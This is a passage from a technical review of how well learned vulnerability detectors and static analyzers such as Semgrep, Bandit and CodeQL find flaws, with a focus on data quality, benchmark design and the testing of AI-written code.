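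A release check could use distance to decide when to trust a label, but the gain would be modest. Accuracy was 71.6% on the nearest 30% of the functions and 53.4% on the farthest 40%. Even among the nearest functions, CodeBERT still flagged about a third of the fixed ones. The detector's own confidence is an even poorer guide. As distance grew, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

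Greater distance from the training data also did not mean lower accuracy. The 2024 CVEs lay farthest from that data on average, but accuracy was lower on new projects, where more than half of the fixed functions triggered a false alarm. Unfamiliar macros and conventions apparently reduce accuracy more than the passage of time does. Projects that adopt an outside detector will usually face this problem, because few projects are in any detector's training data.

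Some flaws are hard to detect in any code. CodeBERT was 72.2% accurate on out-of-bounds writes but only 54.2% accurate on use-after-free flaws, despite 1,636 training examples of the latter. One possible reason is that a short code excerpt may not contain both the call that frees the memory and the later use.

### Wrong labels

Much of the loss comes from the training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) cites audits of older datasets that found between 20% and 71% of labels wrong. These errors usually come from labelling by commit, as in Devign's data.

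Li and colleagues cite an estimate that only 25% of the supposed vulnerability fixes in Big-Vul are valid. If that is about right, the high scores on Big-Vul can't be measuring how well detectors find vulnerabilities. A perfect detector would flag only the quarter of the functions labeled vulnerable that really are, so its recall would be near 25%. In Lu and Lagaisse's test, LineVul had a recall of 86% and a precision of 97%. It must have learned some other difference between the functions labeled vulnerable and the rest, perhaps what distinguishes functions that developers change in a security commit from functions they leave alone.

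Better labels are hard to get. The surest evidence of a vulnerability is a working exploit, but Nong and colleagues cite a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public one. The builders of one benchmark examined 448 CVEs and got 23 usable cases. Commit histories provide thousands of labels, so most detectors train on those.

### Copies on both sides of the split

A random split can put one copy of a function in the training set and another in the test set. The detector can then answer correctly by recalling the label, a problem known as leakage. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which up to 68% of the pairs across training and test data were near duplicates. In their own survey, leakage was a concern for 90 datasets, and the creators of 49 of them had not addressed it.

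Li and colleagues counted duplicates in seven public datasets, treating functions as identical if they differed only in spacing. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed code were repeats of another pair. In Big-Vul, 94% of the pairs had the same code before and after the commit. These are mostly untouched functions that Big-Vul uses as safe examples, so they aren't all errors. But only about 10,000 pairs contain any change. Cleaning the seven datasets reduced the total from 304,726 pairs to 100,745.

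Duplicates across datasets are harder to notice because the datasets have different names. About 70% of PrimeVul's pairs also occur in DiverseVul, so training a detector on one and testing it on the other is not an independent test.

### Balanced test sets

In the public part of Devign's data 46% of the functions count as vulnerable, against 2% in VentiVul. LineVul's results make it possible to estimate how much of the drop this explains. Trained and tested on Devign's data, LineVul had a recall of 55.4% and a precision of 65.7%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 24%. Suppose both rates had carried over to VentiVul unchanged. Then

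precision = (0.554 × 0.02) / (0.554 × 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

The actual figure was 2.0%, because LineVul flagged every vulnerable function and nearly every safe one. So most of the fall in precision would have happened even if the detector had worked as well on new code as on old. For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, LineVul would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% with no loss of recall. VentiVul covers only files with a known flaw, so the share of vulnerable functions in ordinary changes may be even lower.

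### Cues unrelated to the flaw

When a dataset contains wrong labels, copies or code with a common origin, a detector can score higher by learning features that merely accompany the "vulnerable" label. Das and colleagues edited SARD functions to test whether DeepDFA, two other graph-learning detectors (DeepWukong and ReVeal), LineVul and SySeVR rely on such features.

Averaged over the five detectors, about 84% of edits that removed the flaw left the verdict at "vulnerable", so the detectors were mostly not responding to the flaw. Only about 2% of edits that kept the flaw changed the verdict, but that stability is not evidence that the detectors recognized the flaw.

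Harmless changes did worsen results when they affected the cues a detector relied on. One kind of change to the graph, unrelated to the flaw, lowered DeepWukong's recall by 29 points. Cosmetic changes lowered LineVul's precision by 68 points. SARD's test programs follow repetitive templates, which may encourage detectors to learn shortcuts that would be less useful in ordinary projects. Even so, the pattern matches what happened with the real fixes in VentiVul.

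Risse and Böhme tried to fix this by adding altered copies to the training set, so that the detector would learn to ignore the alterations. Performance recovered for the kinds of change used in training but not for others, so each shortcut would have to be fixed separately.

### How much better data recovers

Researchers who work on datasets reasonably reply that most of these detectors learned from bad data and should be retrained on good data and tested again. Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt to show this. They built TitanVul, a training set of 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes, from the seven public datasets. They used one language model to assess whether each commit fixed a vulnerability, a second to critique that assessment, and a third to produce a score from both.

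For testing they built BenchVul, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixes for each of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Seven researchers judged 253 of 275 sampled pairs correct, or 92%. Li and colleagues tested six language models and no graph detector. These are UniXcoder's accuracies in percent, with the share of valid samples that earlier studies had found in each training set:

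| Training data | Valid samples | Own test set | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 25.0 | 77.6 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0 | 59.5 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| CVEfixes | 51.7 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| DiverseVul | 60.0 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| PrimeVul | 86.0 | 54.9 | 64 | 70.6 |
| CleanVul | 90.6 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| TitanVul | not given | 58.4 | 76.7 | 73.0 |

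Scores on BenchVul rise with the share of valid samples, while scores on each dataset's own test set don't. More data didn't make up for lower quality, since training on all the public datasets together, with duplicates removed, gave 64.7%. This is good evidence that cleaner data helps, and that scores on a dataset's own test set are a poor basis for choosing a detector.

The size of the gain is less certain. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 18 points higher on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own held-out functions, which suggests that BenchVul is the easier test. BenchVul includes only flaws that one can recognise from a single function, so it leaves out those that depend on the function's callers. Risse, Liu and Böhme found this dependence in every real vulnerability they examined. BenchVul also isn't purely human code, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some examples when real ones ran short.

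Adding 100 generated examples per weakness type to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul to 87.4%. The same generator produced these examples and the artificial part of BenchVul. The two sets had no duplicates between them, but UniXcoder may have learned the generator's style along with the flaws.

The gain also depended on the model. CodeBERT trained on TitanVul scored 50.4% on BenchVul and found 2.4% of the vulnerable functions. UniXcoder, which scored 73.0% on C and C++, found 55.7% of the vulnerable functions in those languages, so as a release check it would have let more than four in ten through, even though the test left out the hardest cases.

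Safdar and colleagues make a similar case for VulGate, a cleaned collection of 236,663 functions, almost 90% of which have a close counterpart with the opposite label. Their best model, a version of UniXcoder, had an F1 of 88.9% on it. They report a loss of only 4% to 6% on PrimeVul, whereas others had seen drops of 40% to 70% on unfamiliar datasets. However, VulGate includes functions from PrimeVul, so this is a weak test of how well the model handles unfamiliar code.

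Independent tests also support giving detectors more context. One UniXcoder model's F1 on Big-Vul rose from 84.7% to 94.2% when it could read 1,024 tokens of a function instead of 512. Detection evidently gets worse on long functions when a detector reads only the beginning, and ReGVD's training command limits input to 400 tokens. But a longer window adds more of the same function, not its callers, and a high score on Big-Vul is doubtful evidence that a detector can find flaws.

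Ievtushenko and colleagues' experiment is a harder test of the reply, because they drew their pairs from PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate, the datasets that were supposed to solve the problem. CodeBERT had an F1 of 85.9% in Safdar and colleagues' test on VulGate, but between 60.5% and 62.7% on the strict pairs. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the types of weakness and the shortening of long functions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the pairing. Still, training on clean data was not enough for the model to recognise a repair.

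None of these experiments trained a graph-learning detector on the improved datasets. The closest evidence is Zhang and Chen's retest with corrected labels, in which Devign's F1 fell slightly on both datasets.

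## Tests of static checkers on code written by AI

There appears to be no published test of Devign, ReGVD or any similar graph-learning detector on code written by AI agents. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) collects C and C++ functions that developers committed with help from AI tools. It leaves to future research whether detectors trained on human-written code, such as LineVul, also work on such functions. The dataset can't settle the question by itself, because its labels come mostly from static analyzers, and a test against them would largely measure agreement with those analyzers.

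The existing evidence is indirect, consisting of one learned filter from 2023 and several tests of rule-based analyzers such as Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL. A GNN's error rates can't be inferred from an analyzer's because the two fail for different reasons. Most of the tests also use Python, while Devign and ReGVD were trained on C. Still, anyone testing a graph-learning detector on AI-written code would need a security oracle like the ones in these studies, and the studies' results depend heavily on which oracle the researchers chose.

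### A learned filter from 2023

Chan, Kharkar and colleagues at Microsoft (*Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, 2023) trained CodeBERT to recognise vulnerable code while a developer is still typing. Their detector processes code as a sequence of tokens, without a graph. They trained it on more than 500,000 snippets in seven languages that CodeQL had flagged in public GitHub repositories, and on many more that CodeQL had not flagged.

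The researchers tested their detector on generated code using 40 unfinished programs, 29 in Python and 11 in JavaScript, each designed to elicit a particular weakness. Four language models of the time each wrote 25 completions for every program. The researchers discarded the completions that the detector flagged, then ran CodeQL on the rest. Filtering reduced the share of programs with at least one vulnerable completion by up to 90%.

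CodeQL supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts, so this result mainly shows that CodeBERT can imitate CodeQL. The 90% figure also doesn't reflect how many safe completions the detector discarded. On 1,006 snippets from GitHub, 100 of them vulnerable, 41% of the detector's flags were wrong and it missed 37% of the vulnerable snippets.

### Semgrep and Bandit against tests and exploits

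The most informative tests measure analyzers against an independent oracle. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) studied whether analyzer alerts could help a model while it writes code. They first checked how reliable the alerts are by running Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three open-weight models: two from the older Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

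The programs came from three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with separate tests for whether the program works and whether it is secure. BaxBench's tasks are to write web server applications. The researchers used its 84 single-file Python tasks, ran the resulting applications in containers, and attacked them with prepared exploits. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, judge whether each program contained an exploitable vulnerability.

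Lunghi and colleagues compared the checkers' flags with the verdicts only for programs that worked, because an application that never starts can't be exploited, and counting it as secure would distort the results. The table gives their figures in percent, with false-alarm rates calculated from their other figures. It leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench, which produced only 12 working applications. The other two models ran every task three times, so their counts include repeats.

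| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3 | 5.6 | 8 | 83.3 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1 | 5.3 | 6 | 80.0 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0 | 4.2 | 2 | 75.0 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2 | 41.5 | 31 | 68.0 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0 | 32.4 | 36 | 38.6 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6 | 80.0 | 70 | 60.0 |
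| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0 | 81.0 | 71 | 61.2 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5 | 93.8 | 86 | 47.6 |

On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of the insecure programs, so a release check built on them would have missed more than 94%. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no characteristic pattern that a rule could match. Precision was 75% to 83%, but most of the programs were insecure, so for both Qwen models, picking programs at random would have been about as precise. DeepSeek's 75% is based on only 12 flagged programs.

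On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged about a third of the working applications that DeepSeek wrote, including 22 of the 68 that were exploitable and 35 of the 98 that withstood every exploit. Of the flagged applications, 38.6% were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all the working ones, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. Flags were slightly informative for the larger Qwen model, where 68.0% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 61.2% of all the working ones.

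One Semgrep rule causes many of these false alarms. It warns about servers that accept connections from any network address. The warning is often reasonable, but BaxBench requires this setting because its tests have to reach the server from outside the server's container. The rule checks only the code, so it flags the setting even when the specification requires it.

### How RiskyPy chose its tasks

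The analyzers' recall of 80% to 94% on *RiskyPy* may not hold for typical tasks, because Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) selected tasks on which language models tend to write working code that analyzers flag. They combined twelve risky areas of programming, such as shell commands, database queries and XML parsing, and had a language model write a task for each combination without mentioning security. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged the solution of a second model, GPT-4o-mini. When neither analyzer flagged anything, the language model rewrote the task to encourage riskier choices, up to three times.

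Any task whose usual flaw escapes both analyzers therefore tends to drop out, so the misses that would lower recall are not counted. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge this bias. For instance, the analyzers never report missing authorization checks on the benchmark.

The last step may matter less than the choice of areas, though. In the 101-task version described in the paper, the analyzer check eliminated only 12 of 298 combinations, while the requirement that a small model could solve the task eliminated 169. Python programs often run shell commands through `subprocess` and load stored objects with `pickle`, and both analyzers have rules for risky uses of these modules, so the tasks suited the analyzers from the start.

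Semgrep and Bandit flagged 189 of DeepSeek's 211 working RiskyPy programs, including 86% of those that GPT-5.1 judged secure. A check that flags nearly every program will inevitably have high recall. Precision was at most about three percentage points above the share of insecure programs, which is the precision that flagging every program would give.

GPT-5.1's verdicts are themselves uncertain. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on only 33. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so the share of insecure programs could be 40% or 66%, depending on the engineer. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched each engineer's labels on nearly three quarters of the programs, and matched 28 of the 33 labels the engineers shared. GPT-5.1 is therefore about as good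 at this task as a single engineer.

### Human labels for 1,080 samples

People agree more easily when they look for one named weakness. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used 108 Python tasks, each designed to provoke one type of weakness. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written ten solutions per task, reviewing and revising its own code as it went. One reviewer checked all 1,080 samples for their task's weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

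The reviewers found 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep thus looks almost perfect in total, but the individual samples tell against it:

| | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34 | 67 |
| Semgrep | 54 | 52 |
| Flagged by both | 30 | 76 |

By these figures, Semgrep missed about 195 of the roughly 420 vulnerable samples and raised about 210 false alarms on the rest. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, a study that counted Semgrep's flags would have reported nearly the right vulnerability rate while misclassifying more than a third of the samples.

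Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' judgments on 65% of the samples and CodeQL's on 61%. The tools' recall and precision imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so the two researchers may have counted agreement differently. Neither set of figures is impressive, because calling every sample secure would match the reviewers on 61%.

Running both tools catches only slightly more vulnerable samples than running Semgrep alone. If the tools both flagged the same 30% of these samples, at least one tool flagged 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%, compared with 54% for Semgrep. Accepting a flag only when both tools raise it improves precision to 76% but misses 70% of the vulnerable samples.

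In one sample that neither tool flagged, GPT-4o tried to restrict a web redirect to a single trusted domain. Its regular expression checked how the address was written rather than which host the browser would contact, so some addresses passed the check and led to another site. GPT-4o repeatedly presented this code as secure, but it found and fixed the remaining problems once the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects. A rule that only looks for the presence of a check would miss this flaw, much as `n > cap` satisfied the rule for `memcpy` in the C example.

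Most studies of AI-written code lack labels of this quality. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine studies of secure code generation that appeared at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analyzers to assess the code, four of them without any manual inspection. In *LLM-CSEC*, for example, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield on C and C++ programs written by ten models. They counted the tools' warnings, which does not show what share of the flaws the tools detect.

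A static checker may report no flaws of a given type because it cannot detect them. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) had seven AI tools write Python for 81 prompts aimed at twelve types of weakness, then searched the results with CodeQL. CodeQL found no instances of six types. It had no query for three of these. For the other three, a count of zero could mean that the code was free of the flaw or that the queries failed to match it. Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for all six, but its error rates are unknown.

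### Overflows proved by a solver

A mathematical proof looks like the best possible oracle. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used COBALT, a verifier built on the solver Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a formula. COBALT first looks for suspicious code and then translates the danger into a formula for Z3. A typical case in C is

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

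which reserves memory for `n` integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around at 2^32. For n = 2^30 + 1 the requested size is

4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4

so the program gets four bytes for more than a billion integers, and writing them runs far past the end of the buffer. When Z3 finds such a value, Blain and Noiseux count the flaw as proved.

One study compared COBALT with six other tools on 250 programs written by five models for 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of the programs, 90 of them with a proof in the form of a solution from the Z3 solver. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 19 of the 250, or 7.6%. (The abstract attributes this figure to all six tools.) Of the 90 programs with a proof, the six tools missed 88, or 97.8%. CodeQL, run only on these 90, found nothing. Semgrep flagged the other two because they called `strcat`, a risky function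 for joining strings, not because of the overflow.

The 97.8% covers only the 90 programs in which COBALT had found a flaw, so the comparison excludes any flaw that CodeQL or Semgrep could find and COBALT could not. The figure therefore isn't a miss rate for AI-written code in general. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the verifier.

Z3's proof that an overflow is possible also doesn't show that it is exploitable. The formula lets `n` take any value, but the program may get `n` from a caller that never passes more than 100, so the result depends on callers, as in the `average` example. CodeQL's overflow queries generally look for a path from untrusted input, so a missing alert is not always a mistake. The multiplication above also doesn't wrap on a system with a 64-bit `size_t`, where the result, 4,294,967,300, fits.

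Blain and Noiseux attribute the misses to the difficulty of reasoning about such overflows. That explanation is plausible for the 68 C programs. The other 22 are in Python, where ordinary integers do not overflow, so those misses must have another cause.

Blain and Noiseux wrote and ran test programs for seven findings, using input values from Z3 where available. Six produced a fault, including several memory errors. An unguarded multiplication is also worth fixing wherever the size might come from outside. Blain and Noiseux's results are good evidence that common analyzers rarely report this one pattern, though it is easy to describe. A detector trained on enough examples might learn it, but that too is untested.

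Language models did better when they reviewed their own code. They reviewed 89 of the programs with proved flaws, each checked by the model that had written it, and identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so it can't measure false alarms. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its programs as vulnerable, but a reviewer that always answered "vulnerable" would have had the same score.

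### Exploits in programs that passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for flaws in code that analyzers had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. The analyzers flagged 701 and passed 654. An agent built on GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, then read the 654 files and proposed 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of them. A second agent on the same model wrote an exploit for each and ran it in an isolated container. Both steps ran five times, and a result counted only if it occurred in at least three runs.

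The second agent confirmed 120 vulnerabilities in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed. Another 208 attempts produced no evidence of a flaw, though a better exploit or a different environment might have revealed one. The agents never tried to exploit the 419 files in which the first agent had suspected nothing, so there may be more vulnerabilities.

Few of the 120 confirmations involve AI-written code. CyberNative, a collection of deliberately vulnerable programs written by language models, supplied 12. RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for testing agents, supplied 106, and SecurityEval, a hand-made set of programming tasks, supplied 2. Pourleyli and colleagues say that the 12.7% mostly reflects one benchmark.

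The exploits also differ in what they prove. Twenty-nine of the confirmed cases involve weak random numbers, and the agent confirmed every such case it examined. Confirming one often required only showing that the program used a generator not meant for security, which the first agent could already tell from the code. Another 27 involve programs that use up memory or processing time. The same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, and no person checked the results, so the two steps may share mistakes. Still, the analyzers do have gaps in some categories. Neither tool reported any missing authorization checks in the collection, yet the agent confirmed six in files that had passed.

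The two analyzers scanned everything in 77 seconds, while the agents used almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens. A project could more easily run exploit tests on a few suspicious changes than on every change.

### Why the results differ

For a release check, the most useful figure is the share of insecure programs among those that pass. It follows from the published results, and it should be well below the share before the check:

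| Code and tool | Oracle | Insecure before check (%) | Insecure among passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Security tests | 62 | 61 |
| BaxBench by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Exploits | 41 | 42 |
| RiskyPy by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Language model | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-4o samples, Semgrep | Reviewers | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-4o samples, CodeQL | Reviewers | 39 | 32 |

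Passing the check made no difference on SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, but it made some difference for the GPT-4o samples. The largest drop was on RiskyPy, but it is based on only 22 programs that passed.

The oracles err in different directions. A failed exploit doesn't prove that code is secure, so some of the 35 flagged BaxBench applications that withstood attack may be insecure. If so, the analyzers did better than the table suggests. A program that fails a security test has mishandled some input, but an attacker can't always exploit that. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one weakness per sample, so they couldn't judge whether flags for other weaknesses were correct.

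The studies also configured the tools differently. Lunghi and colleagues used a fixed set of 225 Semgrep rules and ignored Bandit alerts with lower severity or confidence, while Pourleyli and colleagues used Semgrep's automatic rule selection and counted every alert from both tools. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because their method ran the analyzer after every line, and CodeQL is too slow for that. A release check runs once per change, so it could include CodeQL. Judging by the GPT-4o samples, adding it might improve precision more than recall.

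These studies differ from a release check mainly in the code they tested. The models mostly wrote short, self-contained programs from a prompt, and no study tested changes that a coding agent had made to an existing project. Most of the tasks also invited insecure code, so 39% to 87% of the programs in the labelled tests were insecure. Ordinary changes presumably contain far fewer flaws, and a detector's precision falls as flaws become rarer. Semgrep's results on the GPT-4o samples imply a false-alarm rate of about 32%. If that rate and its recall of 54% held for code in which 2% of items are vulnerable, as in VentiVul, only about 3.3% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, since ordinary code contains fewer of the risky calls that trigger the rules.

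## How AI-written code differs from the training data

Devign and ReGVD were trained on C functions from a few long-running projects, with labels based on old security fixes. Much of the code agents write today is web code in other languages, with different kinds of flaws. Agents also write C, but the differences between their C and human-written C are smaller and harder to identify.

### Web applications written by agents

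In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications made by vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in plain language and an agent writes the code. They kept only repositories where an AI made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Web applications made up 96% of the collection, mostly in JavaScript, TypeScript, HTML and CSS. The median application had 8,254 lines in 100 files, and the median time from first to last commit was 8.4 days.

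About 11% of the web applications were online, and Deng and colleagues audited 200 of these. Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, searched the code for flaws. Another agent sent harmless probes to the live sites, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining suspected flaws. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Broken access control, such as a missing ownership check, accounted for 29% of the vulnerabilities, injection for 17% and authentication failures for 15%. Buffer overflows, which are common in C code, are rare in JavaScript because the language manages memory automatically.

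Many of these flaws would not show up in the graph of a single function. In one application, the agent wrote a function that checks an API key and applied it to a new group of routes, but left eleven older request handlers unprotected. Deng and colleagues attribute 9% of the vulnerabilities to protections that an agent applied in one place and not in others. Another 11% were in configuration, outside any function. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak of Anthropic's Claude Code that was caused entirely by a mistake in the packaging settings.

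### Length and structure

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects with versions that three models wrote from each function's description and signature. The models used for C were gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all fairly small. The human C functions averaged 26 lines, and the models' versions averaged 7 to 15. The human functions also had more independent paths through the control-flow graph, 6.0 on average against 2.0 to 4.7. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling and unusual cases.

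Newer models write longer functions than older ones. In a sample of 200 tasks per language, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote C functions that were 79% as long as the human-written ones, and Python and Java functions that were almost the same length. A detector that performed poorly on the short functions of older models might therefore do better on current ones.

AI-written functions that developers have accepted into real projects look even more like human code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments attributing code to an AI tool. They matched 36,855 functions and similar units with human code written in the same repositories before the first sign of AI use. They compared the two groups on 77 measures, including properties of control-flow and data-flow graphs extracted with Joern, the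 parser Devign uses. Most of the structural differences were tiny.

This result is less reassuring for a graph-learning detector than it sounds, because the way the code samples were matched explains part of it. Mao and colleagues chose human code within 20% of the AI code's length where they could, so their comparison can't show whether AI-written functions are shorter. The matching also hides differences that come with length, such as the number of branches. Most of the AI code came from ChatGPT, and the collection ends in December 2025, so it is probably more representative of code that developers pasted in and edited than of code that agents committed.

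### Types of weakness in C

Improta and colleagues also ran Semgrep on every function. These are its findings for C, with the last column calculated from the number of functions and their average length:

| Author | All findings | Buffer overflows | Race conditions | Buffer overflows per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 58,061 | 29,164 | 3,089 | 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 48,222 | 22,454 | 5,231 | 5.5 |
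| DeepSeek-Coder | 49,907 | 16,786 | 6,593 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 36,973 | 14,231 | 3,739 | 4.1 |

The study concludes that the models reduced memory-safety problems in C. This is true per function, but the models also wrote far less code. Per line, their code had at least as many buffer-overflow findings as human code. Only gpt-oss had a clearly lower rate of severe Semgrep findings per line than the human authors.

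The mix of weaknesses did change. Race conditions made up 5% of the findings in human C code and 10% to 13% in the models' code. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same tendency, with 18 race-condition findings on its 200 C tasks, compared with 9 for the human versions. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found more high-severity flaws in AI-written code, but it covered only Python and Java, and results from one language are evidently a poor guide to another.

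Mao and colleagues used CodeQL and got 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code, compared with 13.6 for human code. In C, however, the AI code had more alerts, including more high-risk ones. In C++, the human code had more high-risk alerts. The two most common types of alert were for unused values and code that never runs, which are rarely security problems. Neither study checked findings one by one, and analyzers miss many flaws, so the code with more findings may not have more flaws.

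### The labels in LLMVul

Farhad and Dass built LLMVul from C and C++ code in real repositories, which makes it the closest match to the data behind Devign. They scanned about 321,000 commits in 1,200 popular repositories for signs of AI help, mostly the co-author tags tools such as Claude Code add automatically. About 2% of the commits had such signs, and these yielded 21,430 different functions from 226 repositories. They attributed two thirds of the functions to Claude Code. Because they parsed only the lines that a commit added or changed, the dataset probably favours new functions over small edits to old ones, although a release check would have to screen both.

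The labels come from three tools: the scanners Semgrep and Flawfinder, and a set of 54 text patterns. A function counts as vulnerable if at least two tools flagged it, uncertain if one did, and safe if none did. By this rule, 7.2% of the functions are vulnerable and 12.5% are uncertain.

The tools' votes are not very independent. Flawfinder looks for calls to functions on a list of risky ones, and the text patterns also draw on such lists. Two tools may therefore both flag a function for a risky call without either having checked whether the call is safe. Flawfinder would give the same result for `copy_in` and its `size_t` repair, because the repair leaves the call unchanged.

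Farhad and Dass each checked the same 100 flagged functions by hand and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.79). They don't report how many of the 100 were vulnerable, and they didn't check any functions labelled safe. A detector would lose points on LLMVul for finding a real flaw that all three tools had missed, and one that had learned to spot `strcpy` would score well.

The share of functions labelled vulnerable in LLMVul also varies by project. One repository, Serial-Studio, supplies 29% of the dataset's functions, but only 3.4% of those are labelled vulnerable, compared with 20% in the next largest, a programming language called nature. Another 77 vulnerable functions come from Google's security-research repository, where unsafe code may well be deliberate. A detector could gain accuracy on LLMVul just by recognising which project a function came from.

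### Flaws copied from surrounding code

The code an agent writes also depends on the code already in the project. Sun and colleagues tested this by arranging their C and C++ tasks in 20 pairs. The two tasks in a pair were identical, except that the researchers added or removed protections so that similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other. In one pair, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar function in a neighbouring file and copied its bounds check. In the other task, where the researchers had removed that check, the agent left it out too, and the exploit worked.

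When the surrounding code was insecure, the share of answers that compiled and withstood the exploit fell for all five agents, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol fell most, from 91% to 42%. These figures compare secure surrounding code with insecure surrounding code, so they overstate the harm relative to an ordinary project, which contains some of both.

The effect was much smaller when the agent had no need to read the existing code. In a second experiment, three agents each wrote 96 web services next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring services, insecure neighbours lowered the share of new services that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new service made little consistent difference, so the agents seem to copy particular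 patterns rather than become careless in general.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap on the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about copying bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents cited similar code with a similar flaw in about three quarters of their answers.

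A copied flaw resembles an older one, so a detector trained on that project's past flaws is more likely to recognise it. But if the detector has already missed the original in the project's existing code, it will probably miss the copy too. Secure and insecure versions of the agent's code may also differ by a single check, and detectors have done badly at telling such versions apart in human-written code.

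### How often the code is insecure

Published rates run from 7% to 91%, largely because researchers count different things:

| Code | Share insecure | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ functions in repositories (Farhad and Dass) | 7.2% | At least two of three static tools |
| GPT-5.6 Terra repeating tasks that had produced a flaw (Deng and colleagues) | 25.7% | Manual review |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that had tripped older models (Improta and colleagues) | 30.2% | Semgrep |
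| Working web servers by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (Lunghi and colleagues) | 41.0% | Exploits |
| Vibe-coded applications online (Deng and colleagues) | 91.0% | AI audits and two reviewers |

On the tasks given to Claude, Semgrep also flagged 22.7% of the human versions, so the choice of tasks accounts for much of that 30.2%. The US National Science Foundation and the Louisiana Board of Regents helped fund LLMVul, and the Swiss government funded Sun and colleagues. One of the three people who wrote the vibe-coding study works at Microsoft, which sells both coding agents and security tools.

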